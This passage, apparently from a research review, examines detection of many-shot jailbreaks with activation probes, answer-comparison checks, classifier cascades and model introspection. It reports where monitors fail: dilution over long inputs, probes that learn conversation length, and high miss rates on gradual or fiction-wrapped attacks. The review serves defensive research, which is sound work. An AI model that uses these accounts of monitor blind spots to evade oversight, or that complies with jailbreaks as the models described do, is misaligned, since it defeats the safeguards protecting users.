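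A fading harmfulness reading would be a problem for both. Chen and colleagues may have found one, because the activation of their fixed request moved into the region of harmless prompts as they added harmful examples. The interpretation depends on which token they mean by the request's last token. If it was the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness, then the context weakened the harmfulness reading, which actual harmful fine-tuning does not do. If it was the last token of the template, the drift may show only that refusal weakened. Their plot can't be used to tell these cases apart, because its two axes are the directions in which prompts vary most, and these could mix harmfulness with refusal.

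The two theories differ more clearly on how far an activation should move. If activations encode belief as Bigelow and colleagues assume, the shift should grow in proportion to N^(1−β), as the evidence does. With β = 0.5, going from 16 examples to 64 would double the shift, and going to 256 would double it again. If the examples acted like equal training steps, each of these increases would multiply the shift by four. The prediction is only useful if researchers estimate β from the model's answers before checking it against the activations, because otherwise they could choose a β to fit almost any steadily growing shift.

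The scripted argument fits belief updating better than simple accumulation. If each turn added a training step, opposing turns would partly cancel, and the margin should settle as the conversation grew. A model that represents whose turn it is can switch whenever the speaker changes, without new evidence about consciousness. The weight-update identity also allows this switching, since the implicit update can differ at every token, but such updates no longer resemble a single course of training on the conversation.

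The weak effect of fiction is consistent with both theories. An ordinary assistant writes stories when asked, so a story is weak evidence that the speaker is unusual. The story is also a predictable response to the request, so training on it would produce only a small error and a small update.

According to the belief-updating formula, steering with a given strength always adds the same amount to the log odds. But in the chakra conversation, the same steering had opposite effects at different points, which is inconsistent with the formula. Bigelow and colleagues steered along a different kind of direction, so this result may only limit where the formula applies. The weight-update theory can allow for a reversal, because the steering acts through what are in effect different weights at different points, but it doesn't predict when a reversal will happen.

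A stronger test would compare context with real training in the same model. Researchers could fine-tune a model on a set of harmful examples, place the same examples in the original model's context, and measure harmfulness, refusal and position on the Assistant Axis in both cases. They would need to take these measurements at the end of the instruction, at the end of the prompt and during the answer. If training and context moved all three measures by similar proportions, the weight-update theory would have passed a test it could easily have failed. If context mainly moved the model away from the assistant end of the axis while training mainly weakened refusal, they would be different processes that produce the same harmful answers.

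## Can the shift be detected when the model does not resist it?

When a many-shot jailbreak works, the model answers the harmful request much as it would answer any other. A monitor that looks for refusals or hesitation in the text will miss the jailbreak. A probe may still catch it, because it reads the model's activations rather than its text.

Google and Anthropic both use probes to find harmful content in conversations with their models. It is much less clear whether a monitor can detect the shift that the examples cause in the model, rather than the harmful text itself.

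### Three possible alarms

A detector might report any of three things, and each has its own kind of false alarm:

| What the detector reports | A harmless input that could set it off |
|---|---|
| The request or the answer is harmful | A student's question about a famous cyberattack |
| The context is of a suspicious kind | A developer's file of sample conversations |
| The model's state has moved from its default | Any long set of examples that teaches a new task |

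A successful many-shot jailbreak could trigger all three, so comparing such attacks with ordinary short chats can't show which of the three a detector has learned to identify.

None of the three requires the model to resist. A simple probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is an activation and w and b are learned when the probe is trained. The formula does not include the model's answer. Activations can also contain information that does not affect the output, as when the models Zhao and colleagues studied accepted requests that their activations still represented as harmful.

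Long attacks also give a monitor many chances to detect them. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the activations at the first harmful example are the same whether one example follows it or five hundred. The drift that Chen and colleagues measured affects the final request, but a probe that reads every token can also use the activations at earlier examples.

### Finding a short harmful passage in a long input

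Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them only on short inputs, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

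The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, which works badly on long inputs. Suppose harmful tokens score +4, all others score −1, and the probe flags the input when the average is above zero. If 50 of 100 tokens are harmful, the average is 1.5, and the probe catches the attack. But in a 100,000-token input, the same 50 harmful tokens give an average of −0.998, and the probe misses the attack.

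Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, since the maximum is 4 in both inputs. But a long input has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one in a million harmless tokens scores high, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

A compromise is to average within short windows and take the highest of those averages. With windows of ten tokens, a stray +4 among nine scores of −1 averages −0.5 and raises no alarm, while ten harmful tokens in a row average 4. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe of this type, with a weighted average in each window. Its error rates, and those of some alternatives, were:

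| Detector | False alarms, short inputs | False alarms, long inputs | Missed attacks, short inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Same probe, using maximum scores | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| Highest window average (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
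| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The false alarms in the table come from ordinary coding requests. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.71% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity. Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked, missing only 1.34% of the long attacks, but training took 22 times the resources.

Probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models in this comparison, so it makes sense to run a probe first and use a language model only when the probe's result is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification when its score fell below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the cases in between. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

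These long inputs were not many-shot jailbreaks, where dilution should matter less because harmful examples fill nearly all of the context. Conversations that become harmful gradually were harder to detect. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them, and 42.46% of attacks in which another model had rewritten the harmful request as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", which are attacks that adjust to the defence.

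### Probes in a working safeguard

Anthropic's system also monitors the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout each exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

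The labels used to train such a probe apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token as it appears. If an exchange that later becomes harmful starts with the same words as a harmless one, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not raise an alarm.

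They compared the finished system with three earlier ones:

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

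During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. Out of every million exchanges, about 55,000 received a second check and 500 were refused. The probe would be unusable if every alarm blocked an answer, but it works well as a first filter that needs little compute.

The saving in compute is much clearer than the gain in security. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the finished system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. They had found two in 226,000 attempts on the single classifier, but these counts are too small to tell which system is safer. No tester found one method that got the finished system to answer all eight target questions in detail.

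Monitoring the answer should help against many-shot jailbreaks, because the system can stop a harmful answer without identifying how the context produced it. But the separate tests of the probe on recorded jailbreaks used at most 20,000 tokens per exchange, and many-shot attacks can be much longer. The system also covers only a few kinds of harm, so it probably would not detect a model that had learned to insult its users.

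### Is the context suspicious, or only unusual?

Other detectors are designed to recognise an attack by its form. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that a small classifier can separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts using activations from several model families. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separates the goal of a request from its framing and looks for framing unlike that of harmless prompts. Such a detector could in principle flag a many-shot jailbreak on a subject absent from its training data.

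However, high scores on tests like these may not mean much. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for prompt injection, a different attack in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in a document, email or web page that the agent will read. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

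Standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the usual test. But a classifier given only seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text lengths scored 0.91 to 0.98. The attacks in the test came at predictable moments and made the text longer, so a detector could score well without recognising an injection.

Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on harmless inputs that closely matched the attacks. Some came from the same point in the same task, without the injection. Others kept the injection's formatting but contained a harmless notice. Across six open models, the standard probes wrongly flagged a median of 80% of the first kind and 98% of the second. Adding matched harmless inputs to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%. In applications not included in the training data, the new probes still raised few false alarms but caught only 58% of attacks written as plain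 text, compared with 95% for the standard ones.

The same mistake would be easy to make with many-shot jailbreaks. A probe trained on long attacks and short harmless chats could learn to detect length, or the repeated pattern of questions and answers. A fair test would compare the attacks with harmless prompts that have the same length, layout and number of examples.

### Running the request with and without its context

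The weight-update theory suggests a more direct test of whether the model's state has shifted. A monitor could run the final request with and without its context, then compare the activations. Their difference is closely related to the context vector that the theory uses to calculate the implicit weight update.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, tested such a check on prompt injections. They recorded a model's activation for the user's task alone and again after adding an outside document, then applied a linear probe to the difference. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.99 at the best layers of all six models tested, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, even though the probe's training data contained no jailbreaks or malicious instructions.

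The shift was about as large when the model ignored the hidden instruction as when it obeyed. This is good evidence that detection doesn't depend on resistance, but it also means an alarm doesn't show whether an attack worked.

Some harmless texts produced large shifts too. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to summarise 1,000 real chat conversations. For comparison, the shift averaged 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for documents with hidden instructions. The conversations averaged 1.15 when the prompt said only that the text was a conversation, and 0.54 when it firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in the text. The shift therefore seemed to depend on how the model was treating the text, not just on the text itself.

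Harmless many-shot prompts should also produce a large shift, because their examples are meant to change what the model does. If a user sends only the word "fromage", the model may explain what it means, but after 200 French-English word pairs, it will answer "cheese". Some of the shift would also come from the length of the prompt.

An alarm based on the size of the shift would therefore flag many ordinary uses of in-context learning. The direction of the shift might be more informative, for instance if the activation moved away from refusal or from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. But a direction fitted on short prompts may not keep its meaning in long ones, since Lampinen and colleagues saw a factuality direction reverse during a conversation. None of the studies described here has tried using the shift's direction to detect many-shot jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues measured the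 drift of a harmful request but did not build a detector from it.

A monitor could avoid many of these false alarms by comparing the model's answers instead of its activations. It would flag a request that the model answers in context but refuses when the request is sent alone. The translation prompt wouldn't be flagged, because the model doesn't refuse the word "fromage". The monitor would still catch a many-shot jailbreak, as long as the model refuses the final request without the preceding examples.

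This version would make mistakes too. It would raise a false alarm if a model refused the question "How do I kill it?" on its own but answered it after a conversation about a frozen computer program. It would also miss an attack whose last message looks harmless without the rest of the conversation.

The check need not take much extra computation. Abdelnabi and colleagues' method requires two passes through the model, but the pass without the context is short. For a 50-token request after 32,000 tokens of context, it adds less than 0.2% to the number of tokens the model reads. In Chen and colleagues' tests of a different defence, rereading a whole prompt with 64 examples added about 0.9 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B. Writing a second answer takes more computation, though its first few words would usually reveal a refusal. The monitor would have to identify where the request begins, which is not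 always obvious when the whole attack arrives as one message.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that methods based on activations also can't be used on hosted and third-party models, because users of those models can't see the activations. A business that builds on someone else's model could still compare answers.

### Can a model notice the change itself?

If a model could detect that its context had changed its behavior, a monitor could find the shift by querying the model. The most relevant evidence concerns text that someone else wrote but presented as the model's own, like the examples in a many-shot jailbreak.

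Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models harmless questions about their preferences, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text that argued for the other choice, written as if the model had produced it. They inserted this text as part of the model's reasoning, as the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer. They checked whether the model returned to its usual choice and whether it could say that the text was not its own.

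Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have replaced, identified 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences. It never disowned text that Wang and colleagues had not changed. When asked in the most effective way, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, so the lower rates partly reflect how they asked the question.

Whether a model noticed an insertion was largely unrelated to whether it resisted it, with a correlation of 0.08 across all models and conditions. When the inserted text was the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 identified it but still followed it in 28% of cases. When the text was a complete earlier answer, the model did this in only 4% of cases, but in another 28% it returned to its usual choice without identifying the insertion. A model could therefore recognise that the answers in a many-shot jailbreak are not its own and still continue the pattern.

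These tests used one insertion at a time, and some models relied on superficial clues. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the inserted messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its verdict.

Models also respond differently to their own writing when nobody asks about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is lower when a model is more confident about the next token. Five chat models read their own and each other's answers, and each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal measure of how surprising the latest token was.

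A monitor could use this signal to spot invented answers, but the signal would probably fade during a many-shot jailbreak. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answers falls as examples accumulate, so the answers become less surprising as the attack becomes more effective. The signal also could not separate harmful examples from harmless ones written by a user, because the model wrote neither.

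Other researchers test whether models notice changes made directly to their activations. They add a vector that represents a concept, then ask the model whether it detects anything unusual:

- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open models detected such vectors at moderate rates, with no false positives. Removing the refusal direction improved detection by 53%, so a model that has stopped refusing has not necessarily lost this ability.
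- *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) separates noticing a vector from naming its concept, using 821 concepts and two very large open models. As the title suggests, a model may detect that something has changed without being able to say what.
- In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters gave "no" as its most likely answer whether or not researchers had added a vector. Its middle layers nevertheless showed signs that it had detected the change.

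A probe on the middle layers might therefore succeed where a direct question fails. But a many-shot jailbreak changes the activations through the text, so they stay consistent with it, unlike activations changed by an added vector. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can tell intended from unintended outputs by checking the text against their earlier internal intentions. After hundreds of examples of compliance, the model may intend to comply, and the comparison would then find no mismatch.

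### Detecting an error without being able to correct it

A detector would be more useful if its direction could also be used to undo the shift. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested this on factual errors. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and trained probes to predict which answers would be wrong. They then steered each model along its probe's direction at six strengths.

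Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models. The probes did better than chance on the larger models, but their best AUROC scores were only 0.58 to 0.73. On all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its answer indicated errors better than the probes did. The probes' advantage was that they could give a warning before the model had written anything.

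The failure shows that a direction can predict an error without controlling it. Roy and colleagues changed only one layer at one token, so other forms of steering might still work. Some of the answers may also have been impossible to correct, since steering can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Refusal is a more promising target, because a jailbroken model usually retains the ability to refuse, and steering can make chat models refuse. But the kinds of steering that Ackerman and Panickssery tried against many-shot jailbreaks did not work well.

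A safeguard can also work without correcting the model. The system only has to withhold a harmful answer, as Anthropic's classifiers do, whereas a user who gets a wrong answer to a trivia question still needs the right one.
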